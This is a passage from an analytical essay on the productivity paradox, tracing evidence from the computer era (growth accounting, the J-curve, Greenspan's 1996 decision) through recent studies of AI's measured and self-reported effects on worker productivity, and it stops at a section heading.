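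Solow was teasing two authors and offered no explanation, but the mismatch between computer use and productivity growth was real. About a quarter of American workers used a computer in mid-1987 and about half did roughly ten years later, according to The New York Review of Books. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that growth in output per hour fell from 2.9% a year in 1948–73 to 1.1% afterwards, and TFP growth fell from 1.9% to 0.2%.

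People have used Solow's remark to ask both why computers added so little to growth and why growth fell in the 1970s. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, thought the fall in growth was a problem but "not a computer problem". Explaining why computers added little would still leave the 1970s slowdown unexplained.

### Too few computers to matter

The simplest explanation for the missing gains is that businesses did not own enough computers. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, applied growth accounting to computers as a separate kind of capital:

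contribution to output growth = computers' share of income × growth of computer capital

By their estimates, computers made up 2.0% of the value of the capital stock in 1993 and earned 0.9% of income. Economists can't observe the income share directly, so they work it out from what a computer must earn to be worth buying. In 1997, a personal computer lost about 30% of its value a year through depreciation and another 34% because new computers were getting cheaper. To earn the same 4% net return as other equipment, it had to bring in 68% of its value a year. Multiplying that rate by the value of all computers and dividing by total income gives the share.

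Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, give all the terms of the formula for American nonfarm businesses.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers' share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Growth of computer capital, per year | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Contribution to output growth, percentage points | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Output growth, per year | 3.13% | 2.82% | 4.90% |

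For 1991–95, the calculation is 1.4% × 17.5%, or about 0.24 points. (For the other periods, this multiplication gives slightly different results from the table because Oliner and Sichel calculated each year separately.) Businesses were adding computers rapidly, but computers earned only 1.4% of income, so even 17.5% growth added little to the total. In their 1994 paper, Oliner and Sichel estimated that computers contributed 0.21 points of the 2.27% annual growth in 1980–92, and they concluded that the apparent puzzle came from unrealistic expectations.

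Critics disputed the formula's assumption that a computer earns no more than any other investment. Oliner and Sichel tried higher returns and got a contribution of 0.3 to 0.4 points. Haimowitz (1998), in *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?*, found 0.31 points for 1972–96 under the standard assumption and 0.60 under the most generous alternative, in which other firms also learn from one firm's investment how to produce more. Even the higher figure would have been only about a fifth of output growth.

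The small contribution of computers to growth is easier to accept once the change people notice is measured as a percentage, as growth is. In Triplett's example, the average American grocery store carried about 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Shoppers saw about 450 new products a year after 1972, compared with 280 before, but the range grew by only 3.5% a year, down from about 6%. As Gordon also pointed out, a larger economy needs more innovation to keep growing at the same rate, and Triplett suspects that many economists forgot this when they counted innovations. He did not claim to know whether innovation had slowed in percentage terms, because nobody had done the historical research.

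### What happened inside firms

National totals can hide large gains at the firms that use a technology well. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) compares growth in computer capital with growth in output and productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, extra computers added about as much output as their cost would imply, but over five to seven years they added up to five times as much.

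A likely reason for the difference is that firms needed years to change how they worked. An insurer that computerises its claims forms but still passes each claim through the same four departments saves some typing. Letting one employee with a computer handle the whole claim may save several days and several people's work, but the insurer first has to retrain staff and redesign their jobs. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, reviewed case studies and statistical studies of firms and concluded that such organisational investments strongly affect how much a firm gains from computers.

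If the whole economy had earned five times the normal return on computers, they would have added about one percentage point a year to growth in the 1980s (5 × 0.21), or nearly half of all growth. That seems too much to attribute to computers alone, and some of the extra output was presumably a return on the retraining and redesign, which also cost money.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Firms that are doing well for unrelated reasons may buy more computers. Errors in recording a firm's computers distort one-year changes more than longer ones, so they could make the short-run effect look too small. And a large firm can take customers from its rivals, which raises its own output but not the country's. The study is therefore better evidence that the gains took years than of how large they were.

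Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the link between computers and productivity appeared in firms well before it appeared in national figures. This is compatible with Oliner and Sichel's arithmetic, since computers can greatly raise productivity in firms that use them well and still be too small a part of the economy to change its growth rate much.

### The surge after 1995

Growth in American output per hour rose from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel divide the increase as follows.

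| Source of the faster growth | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| More computers, software and communications equipment per hour worked | 0.46 |
| Faster TFP growth in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Faster TFP growth in making other chips | 0.11 |
| Faster TFP growth in the rest of business | 0.32 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Slower improvement in the skills of the workforce | −0.13 |
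| Total (rounded) | 1.05 |

The first two rows add up to about two thirds of the acceleration. Using the same method as before, the researchers who in 1994 had found no great effect from computers now attributed most of the acceleration to them. The result changed because computer capital was growing twice as fast as in the early 1990s and its share of income had risen.

Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, reached a similar result with a broader measure of output that includes the services of houses and household appliances. They attribute 0.49 points of the acceleration between 1990–95 and 1995–98 to more capital per hour and 0.63 to TFP. They trace the investment boom to computer prices, which fell by 15% a year in 1990–95 and then by 28% a year, leading firms to buy computers in place of other equipment and labour.

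Someone using the 1994 arithmetic to forecast growth would have missed all this. The formula calculates how much a given increase in computer capital will add to output, but the forecaster has to estimate the increase. Haimowitz, writing in 1998 with figures that ended in 1996, still described computers' contribution as modest, although he thought it might grow.

Economists also disagreed about how much the use of computers was adding, even with the boom under way. Oliner and Sichel compare four estimates of the contribution of hardware alone:

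- Karl Whelan got 0.82 points for 1996–98, because he assumed that a computer stays fully productive until its owner scraps it.
- Oliner and Sichel got 0.58 points for the same years, after allowing for some loss of usefulness with age.
- Jorgenson and Stiroh got 0.36, mainly because business computers are a smaller part of their broader economy and because they assume that new equipment takes a year to become productive.
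- Michael Kiley got −0.27 for 1985–98. He subtracted the disruption that firms suffer when they install new systems, and investment was growing so fast that the disruption outweighed the benefit.

Oliner and Sichel reply that most of these costs disappear in Kiley's model once the investment boom ends, whereas real computer systems need expensive support for as long as people use them. But the estimates vary widely because they depend heavily on assumptions that cannot be checked against the national accounts.

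### Making computers and using them

The surge had two easily confused sources. A chipmaker that gets more chips from the same workers and machines has higher TFP. A bank that buys computers made with those chips gets more output per hour of work, but its TFP does not change if the extra output only matches the expected return on the extra equipment.

Semiconductors were equal in value to only 0.9% of business output in 1996–99, but Oliner and Sichel estimate that TFP in making them grew by 45% a year, enough to add about 0.4 points to annual TFP growth for all business (0.9% × 45%). They inferred the 45% from prices. If chip prices fall steeply while chipmakers' wages and materials cost the same, chipmakers must be getting more efficient, or they would go bankrupt.

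Weaker demand from the financial crises of 1997–98 in Asia and Latin America does not seem to explain the fall in prices. It should have reduced chipmakers' profits, but Intel, the largest chipmaker, increased its profit margin from an average of 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99.

Economists disagreed more about how much the rest of the economy had improved. Gordon argued in 1999 that it had not improved at all, apart from the temporary boost to productivity from a booming economy. He put the lasting increase in productivity growth at about 0.3 points, all of it from making computers. Government statisticians revised the national accounts that October. With the new figures and a few more months of data, his estimate rose to 0.5 points, and computer making could explain only 0.3 of them. Early figures for 2001 also weakened his argument, because they showed output per hour rising by 2% despite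 a recession.

Jorgenson and Stiroh were cautious for a different reason. They found little sign that computers had raised TFP in the industries using them. Finance, insurance and other services had bought computers heavily and still had slow productivity growth, although this may partly reflect how badly statisticians measure these industries' output.

The best-known gains from using computers came in retail and wholesale trade. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, found in 2001 that six industries accounted for nearly all of the acceleration in productivity growth after 1995: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. Walmart had combined barcode scanning and electronic links to its suppliers with very large stores, and its competitors had to copy it. American shops had used barcode scanners since the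 1970s, so these gains came long after the device was introduced, as they had with the electric motor.

The web, the change most people noticed in those years, probably contributed little to the early part of the surge. Oliner and Sichel start from a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales in 1999, mostly between businesses. They assume that selling online saved 10% of the cost of doing business the old way, since studies had found books and CDs 9 to 16% cheaper online. The saving comes to $15 billion, or about 0.2% of the $7 trillion that businesses produced. Spread over four years, it adds well under a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. This estimate excludes companies' spending on servers and networks, which is counted in the larger contribution of computer capital.

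### The slowdown after 2004

In 2000, most of these researchers expected the faster growth to last for a while. Oliner and Sichel suspected that a sizeable part of it would persist for several years. David and Wright had also seen signs of faster TFP growth to come, partly from the history of electricity. Jorgenson and Stiroh supported higher forecasts too, but warned that these depended on chips and computers continuing to improve quickly. The faster growth lasted about four more years. Growth in output per hour then fell by more than half, and mismeasurement explains only a minority of the fall. Gordon concluded in 2012 that the computer revolution's main effect on productivity had "withered away".

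We would expect a brief boom if much of the gain came from changes that firms could make only once, such as large retailers reorganising their warehouses and checkouts. The shift to imported computers also shrank the industry with the fastest TFP growth.

In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues asked whether computers had raised productivity even as much as economists believed. They compared 387 American manufacturing industries between 1980 and 2009, ranking them by the share of their investment spent on computers. Manufacturing is a reasonable sector to study because its output is easier to measure than services output, and because manufacturers do far more than their share of formal research (*The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth*, 2017).

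Productivity grew much faster in computer-heavy industries, but almost entirely because of the 28 industries that make computers and related electronics. Across all industries, one that was a standard deviation above average in computer investment gained about 10% per decade on the others. Among the 359 industries that don't make computers or related electronics, the computer-heavy ones gained a lead of only a few percent in the late 1990s, which shrank after 2001 and was gone by 2009.

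They wondered whether spending on office computers was the wrong measure for a factory, so they also used surveys of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools. In the 120 industries with suitable data, heavy users of these technologies had faster productivity growth in the 1980s and 1990s. This advantage also stopped growing after 1999.

More surprisingly, output per worker rose in these computer-heavy industries because employment fell faster than output. Their sales declined relative to those of other industries from the 1990s onwards, even though a firm that uses computers to cut its costs should be able to lower its prices and sell more. Poorly measured quality could make their real output look too low, but it could not explain the relative fall in the dollar value of their sales.

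Because the study compares industries, it would miss any productivity gain that computers brought equally to all of them. It also covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out the gains in retail and wholesale, and it does not separate the effect of computers from that of foreign competition. Acemoglu and colleagues accept the first two limitations and claim only that economists had declared the paradox dead too early.

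One result fits the evidence from firms rather well. An industry's computer spending around 1977–82 was the best predictor of its productivity growth in the 1990s, and its spending in 2002–07 was the worst. This is consistent with a delay of a decade or more between buying computers and benefiting from them. However, none of the measures predicted which industries would do well in the 2000s.

### Greenspan's decision in 1996

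Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, is famous for seeing the surge before the official statistics showed it. In September 1996, unemployment was just over 5%, lower than many economists thought an economy could sustain without rising inflation. Official figures showed slow productivity growth, so higher wages should soon have forced firms to raise prices. Several of his colleagues wanted to raise interest rates before that happened.

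Greenspan distrusted the productivity figures. When his staff broke them down by type of business, the breakdown showed measured productivity falling for years in much of the service sector, which he found hard to believe of firms that were investing heavily in computers. He gave more weight to company profits, orders for high-technology equipment and what businesses told the Federal Reserve. Pay was rising and inflation was barely rising, yet profit margins were healthy, which makes sense if workers are producing more per hour. The Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate at 5.25% until raising it in March 1997.

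Later data mostly supported Greenspan. Statisticians first reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 0.7% in the spring of 1997, then revised this to 2.7%, according to Left Business Observer's *Where's the payoff?* (1997). In the figures Oliner and Sichel used in 2000, it had grown almost 2.7% a year since the start of 1996. They also note that output had grown about half a point a year faster since 1995 when measured by adding up incomes instead of spending. Profits are part of those incomes, so the profits Greenspan had been watching were a useful signal. Inflation fell until 1998, and unemployment was down to about 4% by 2000.

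Greenspan was right that productivity was speeding up, but the revised data did not clearly show that the old figures for services were as wrong as he had supposed. The revisions still showed growth of only 1.6% a year in 1991–95, so statisticians had not been overlooking a long boom. Jorgenson and Stiroh, also using revised data, found slow productivity growth in finance and other services.

Central bankers still cite this decision when they discuss AI, but one success is weak evidence for a method. Suppose that reading profits and business reports to spot turning points either works 80% of the time or is no better than a coin toss, and that we consider the two equally likely. One correct call raises the probability that the method works from 50% to only about 62% (0.4 ÷ 0.65). Even that is too high if we remember Greenspan's call because it succeeded and have forgotten similar ones that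 failed.

Luck helped too. A strong dollar and cheap oil held down prices in 1997 and 1998, so inflation might have stayed low even with a smaller productivity boom. The decision was also easy to reverse, because the Federal Reserve could have raised rates a few months later if prices had started to climb.

Before 1996, people had made much the same argument, that visible advances in technology implied hidden productivity gains. A forecaster who relied on it in the 1980s would have expected a boom about ten years too early. People made the argument again about the productivity slowdown after 2004, but most of that slowdown turned out to be real.

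## Hidden investment and the productivity J-curve

Firms had to reorganise around electric motors and computers before they gained much from them. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that such reorganisation also distorts the statistics, making measured productivity too low at first and its growth too high later.

Economists count spending on training, software and redesigned work as intangible investment, because it yields future output without producing a building or machine. American statisticians count software and research as investment but treat most of the rest as a running cost. GDP therefore includes an office that a firm pays its employees to build, but not the value of a reorganisation it pays them to carry out, so measured output and productivity are too low.

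Once the new organisation is in place, it helps produce ordinary goods. But statisticians do not count it as an input, so they attribute the extra output to TFP. On a graph, the error in measured TFP dips below zero and then climbs above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. For one year, their firm moves five of them to redesigning the work, so output falls to 95. The redesign is worth the 5 units they would otherwise have made. When they return to production, output rises to 108. The redesign loses a fifth of its original value each year, so using it costs 1 unit a year, ignoring interest. From the year after their return, one worker keeps it up to date.

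true productivity = (measured output + hidden investment) ÷ (workers + hidden capital used)

| | Measured output | Hidden investment | Hidden capital used | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redesign | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| First year of gains | 108 | 0 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Upkeep | 107 | 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

In the redesign year, measured productivity falls by 5%, although the workers produce as much value as before. It then rises by 13.7% (108 ÷ 95), about twice the true gain of 7%. Most of the excess comes from five people returning to tasks whose output statisticians count. In the last row, the uncounted output and uncounted input cancel out, so the measured figure is right even though hidden investment continues.

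Both errors affect TFP. Labour productivity suffers only from the missing output, because it never counts capital as an input.

### The formula for a whole economy

An earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, gives the error for each type of investment:

missed TFP growth = hidden investment per dollar of visible investment × visible investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

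Suppose software investment is 2% of output and grows by 8% a year, while the capital stock grows by 5%. If each dollar of software investment comes with $9 of hidden investment, statisticians miss 9 × 0.02 × (8 − 5) = 0.54 percentage points of growth a year. If growth in software investment slows to 5%, the error disappears. If it slows to 3%, they overstate growth by 0.36 points. Hidden investment, however large, therefore distorts growth figures only when it grows faster or slower than the capital stock.

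### Estimating hidden capital from stock prices

No one records hidden capital, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from what investors pay for companies. If a company has $100 million of ordinary assets and $10 million of accumulated research spending, and its shares and debts are worth $130 million, investors seem to value each dollar of research at $3. The extra $2 may reflect know-how and organisation that came with the research, or what it would cost a competitor to catch up quickly.

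"The Productivity J-Curve" uses about 665,000 observations of listed American companies from 1961 to 2017. It finds that a dollar of ordinary assets adds about $1 to a company's market value, while a dollar of research adds $2 to $3. The paper has no similar data for computers, so it assumes that a dollar of hardware or software adds $10, because an older study had estimated about $12. That estimate was imprecise and is compatible with anything from about $4 to $20.

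| | Market value per dollar | True TFP above official TFP | Error in growth, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $2–3, estimated | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Hardware | $10, assumed | 4.4% at the end of 2016 | Overstated by about 0.2 points |
| Software | $10, assumed | 18.2% at the start of 2017 | Understated by about 0.9 points |

Research spending makes little difference to the TFP estimate because firms have increased it steadily for decades, so investment and capital grow at similar rates. Software investment, however, has kept growing faster than the stock of software capital. Altogether, the 2018 version puts true TFP 22% above the official level at the end of 2017, where the data end, with the gap still widening. The 2021 article lowers the estimate for that date to 15.9%.

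Even the lower figure depends on treating high share prices as evidence of hidden capital, but share prices also reflect monopoly profits and optimism. Feng reports that seven large American technology companies lost about $800 billion of market value on 23 July 2026, and they cannot have lost that much know-how in a day. Averaging over many companies and years reduces this problem, but the estimated value of research still rose and fell with the market.

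Other methods give much smaller corrections. Byrne and colleagues counted training and other missing intangibles, which added about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour in 1995–2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues added 0.9 points to TFP growth for the same years, probably in large part because they assumed $9 of hidden investment for every dollar spent on computers and software.

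Their estimates also fail to explain the two best-known productivity puzzles. The gap between true and official TFP became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark about computers. Statisticians missed the most growth at the end of that decade, when measured productivity was booming, with software alone accounting for about 1.6 points a year. Correcting for hidden investment also makes the slowdown after 2004 larger. Measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year to 0.40%, while corrected growth fell from 2.53% to 0.85%. Hidden investment may have been large, but in the computer age it did not produce a simple pattern of weak measured growth followed by strong growth.

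### AI in American factories

Evidence from individual firms fits the sequence better. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a Census Bureau survey of manufacturing plants in 2021 and a separate panel of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The surveys predate chatbots, so AI here means systems such as cameras that spot defects, software that schedules maintenance, and robots that learn. About 23% of plants used at least one such system.

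Before any adjustment, plants that use more AI look more productive, but they also tend to be larger and better equipped. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for these and many other differences and finds that a plant one standard deviation above average in AI use had 1.3% lower TFP. Earlier productivity did not predict AI use, which is evidence against the explanation that struggling plants turned to AI in the hope of recovering.

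To get closer to cause and effect, the 2025 study compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. The second group used more AI. If the groups differed in no other relevant way, AI should explain any gap in their productivity. This method gives a TFP loss of about 44%. The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise. These plants made up about 3% of the sample and were less digitised than most, so the figure is weak evidence about a typical plant.

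Managers who overrate their plant's expertise may also run it badly in other ways, which would exaggerate the estimated loss. McElheran and colleagues checked this in workshops that make small custom orders. Expertise there made no difference to AI use and almost none to productivity, as we would expect if AI caused the losses elsewhere. When they instead tracked individual firms from 2012 to 2017, greater AI use went with a performance loss of about 2%, a more believable estimate for the average firm.

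The gains came later. Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived until 2021 had faster growth in sales, employment and output per worker over those four years. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity. Older firms gained less. The comparison leaves out firms that closed, so it probably overstates the benefits of AI. The data also do not show whether the gains eventually offset the losses.

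McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses mostly to real disruption, whereas the original J-curve is about output that statisticians fail to count. Plants that adopted AI kept more half-finished goods in stock, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants also abandoned useful habits, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers, which accounts for roughly half of their loss. So even if these plants were building new hidden capital, they were also destroying some of what they had. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can take years to produce gains, but much weaker evidence that true productivity does not fall in the meantime.

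### What would count against the J-curve

A forecaster can use the J-curve to excuse weak productivity growth as a sign that firms are investing, and can read strong growth as a sign that the investment is paying off. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, note that AI investment has surged while TFP growth has stayed near its historical average, and call this consistent with the early part of a J-curve. The same pattern is equally consistent with AI having done little for productivity. Much of the surge has also gone into data centres and chips, which statisticians count, so that part is not hidden investment.

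Their model cannot settle the matter, because it assumes that firms must build intangible capital before they benefit. Their data on bank loans show that, since early 2023, banks have expanded investment credit to the industries that supply AI infrastructure about 6% more than to their other business customers, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. This suggests strong demand for data centres but does not show how much firms that use AI are spending on reorganisation.

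Jason Furman told Feng in July 2026 that some firms are in the dip of the J-curve because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but don't yet know how. He thinks most firms have not really adopted it and perhaps 10% have made large gains. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculated that TFP was falling in 2026 and saw no AI miracle. Furman's account could be true even if Mihov's figures are right, so the J-curve is hard to test with national totals.

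Syverson, one of the J-curve's inventors, wrote for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026 that it is too early to say precisely where AI is on the curve. He notes that earlier technologies could depress measured productivity for well over a decade, so even persistently slow growth alongside wide adoption would not show that AI was having no effect. That is a good reason not to dismiss AI, but it also means that slow growth is not evidence of a coming boom. Goraya's *The Rise of Intangible Capital and the Macroeconomic Implications* presents a model in which the shift towards software and other intangibles makes investment more costly to carry out and can lower aggregate productivity without a rebound necessarily following.

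The timing of investment offers a better test. Once intangible spending stops growing faster than the capital it has built up, the formula implies that measured TFP growth is no longer too low. If measured growth stays weak for several years after that, the true gains were small. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, slides for an Australian workshop, Syverson (2022) suggested that the first half of software's curve might already be over. If so, some of the faster growth since 2022 could be a delayed return on older software, and forecasters should not credit all of it to AI.

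In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that $107 billion of hidden spending would account for the 0.55-point shortfall in GDP growth. That is $2.70 to $4.10 for every dollar that companies visibly invested in AI. They considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller. However, hidden spending that stays at $107 billion a year lowers measured growth only in the year it begins. After that, it keeps measured GDP too low without affecting its growth rate.

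For hidden investment to lower measured growth by half a percentage point every year, it has to rise by half a percent of GDP every year, or about $150 billion at the current size of the American economy. After five years, the increase would be equivalent to moving one worker in forty to training and redesign. Employers would notice a shift that large, and a survey could measure it. If the survey found far fewer workers doing this, the J-curve could not explain a half-point shortfall in growth.

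Firms that adopted AI early should also pull ahead of similar firms that did not, as the surviving manufacturers did. The comparison needs to include firms that failed. If early adopters are still behind after they finish retraining and reorganising, forecasters should stop assuming that later adopters just need more time to do better.

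## How well people judge what AI does for their own work

To say accurately how much time AI saves them, workers have to estimate how long a job would have taken without it, which they never see. Most workers in the Ipsos survey said that AI had saved them time. If such answers were accurate, they could let forecasters avoid the long wait for firms to reorganise and for statisticians to record the results.

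### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well programmers judge AI's effect on their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

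| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it had taken about 80. Because the trial included so few people, the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. That range barely excludes no effect, but it is far from the 20% saving the programmers believed they had made. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the programmers misjudged AI than that AI slowed them down.

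They were reasonably good at judging how long tasks would take, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

Screen recordings suggest some reasons. When programmers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output, and not visibly doing anything. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, and waiting took 4%, or about 5 minutes. People probably forget these short stretches more easily than the moment when AI wrote, in a few seconds, code that would have taken them half an hour.

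Some programmers also said AI made the work easier. If people judge time partly by effort, easier work will seem faster. Becker and colleagues found only mixed evidence that programmers were accepting slower work because it took less effort, but this would explain why many kept using Cursor even though it slowed them down.

The setting was unfavourable to AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the slowdown was larger on tasks that programmers knew well. Becker and colleagues noted that AI might speed up work on small new projects, and that better models might speed up even these programmers.

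### Newer models and missing tasks

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. AI should have helped the new programmers more, because they worked on smaller and less mature projects, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

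METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work for the study.

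Even a few tasks held back from a trial can change its result a lot. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on tasks that programmers submit and 60% on those they hold back, and that the held-back tasks would take up a tenth of their working time without AI. The overall saving is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 9.6%, more than twice what the trial would measure. An online reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used assumptions chosen to favour a large effect and estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

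METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that recent models were materially speeding up programmers. That is probably right, but the trial does not show by how much.

METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot didn't measure the full gain from using it. But unless Opus 4.6 slowed people down badly, Fable 5 made them much faster at this task than they would have been without AI. This finding may not apply to work whose results are harder to score than a program's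 running time.

The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. Programmers may still misjudge that effect, because even with better models they cannot see how long a task would have taken without AI.

### Where measurement finds gains

One of the best-known measured productivity gains from AI is in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with those who didn't. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

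Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled gained only a little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. This fits METR's first trial, in which experts worked on code they knew well. The gains a new employee reports are therefore a poor guide to what a veteran will get from the same tool.

Experiments with programmers had also found gains before METR's trial. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, AI cut the time needed to write a very basic web server by 56%. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. These results do not contradict METR's, because short, self-contained tasks suit AI better than changes to a huge project with unwritten conventions.

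Studies of everyday programming found that output rose by 14 to 51%, but they measured output with counts such as lines of code and submitted changes. Those counts can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes longer code or programmers split their work into smaller pieces. The customer support study used a better measure, resolved problems, which is close to what the company is trying to deliver.

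Even a real gain at one stage of production may not reach the final product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding assistants and agents at different times. Both tools raised coding productivity, but software output rose less than this gain would imply. With agents, the main obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

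A programmer in such a firm could truthfully report saving several hours a week, while colleagues lose some of that time reviewing the code. A survey about each person's own use of AI would record the programmer's saving but could easily miss the reviewers' lost time.

### What happens to a saved hour

Scientists report some of the largest time savings. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or about 15% of a 45-hour week. They mostly put the time back into research, but nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

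The two answers can both be true if AI speeds up thinking and writing more than laboratory work. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and has the staff and equipment to test ten. If AI helps its scientists come up with 13 in the time they save, the laboratory still tests only ten, and its backlog grows by three a month. The scientists may still make more discoveries if they can pick the ten most promising ideas out of the 13, so a growing backlog does not show that the saved time was wasted.

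The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and the survey did not measure how many discoveries they made. They also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. Most of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI tools, although the growing backlog is not a flattering result.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) used OpenAI's records to analyse more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of requests, for example by asking it to clarify or revise something. Of those who also answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help people finish research tasks faster. That is a weaker reason to expect this if most of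 the tasks AI speeds up are not the ones that limit discovery.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses official Danish records to look for effects of the time workers save with AI chatbots. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered its 2024 survey, which covered 11 occupations that chatbots could readily affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. The researchers linked the answers to monthly records, then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after the release of ChatGPT.

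They found no effect on pay or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% by the end of 2024. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity. Employers that encouraged chatbots did not hire fewer people than other employers, even for junior jobs.

The workers may still have saved the time they reported. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average saving at 3% of working time. If that raised output by 3% and employers passed a third of the gain on to workers, pay would rise by 1%, which is too little for the later study to rule out. Recorded hours would not change if people used the saved time for other work. About 85% of users reported spending it on other tasks, about 30% reported spending more time on the same task, and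 fewer than 10% reported taking more breaks or leisure.

AI itself created some of the work that filled the time. Of the new AI-related tasks workers described, 35% involved checking AI output or complying with rules and ethical standards. Another 26% involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, which could be hidden investment of the kind the J-curve describes. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported new work because of chatbots, much of it monitoring students' use of AI.

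The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents became common, and many of the workers negotiate pay only once a year. The comparison would also miss any effect AI had on users and non-users alike. The study is good evidence against large early effects on pay and employment, but it does not measure output.

### What executives report

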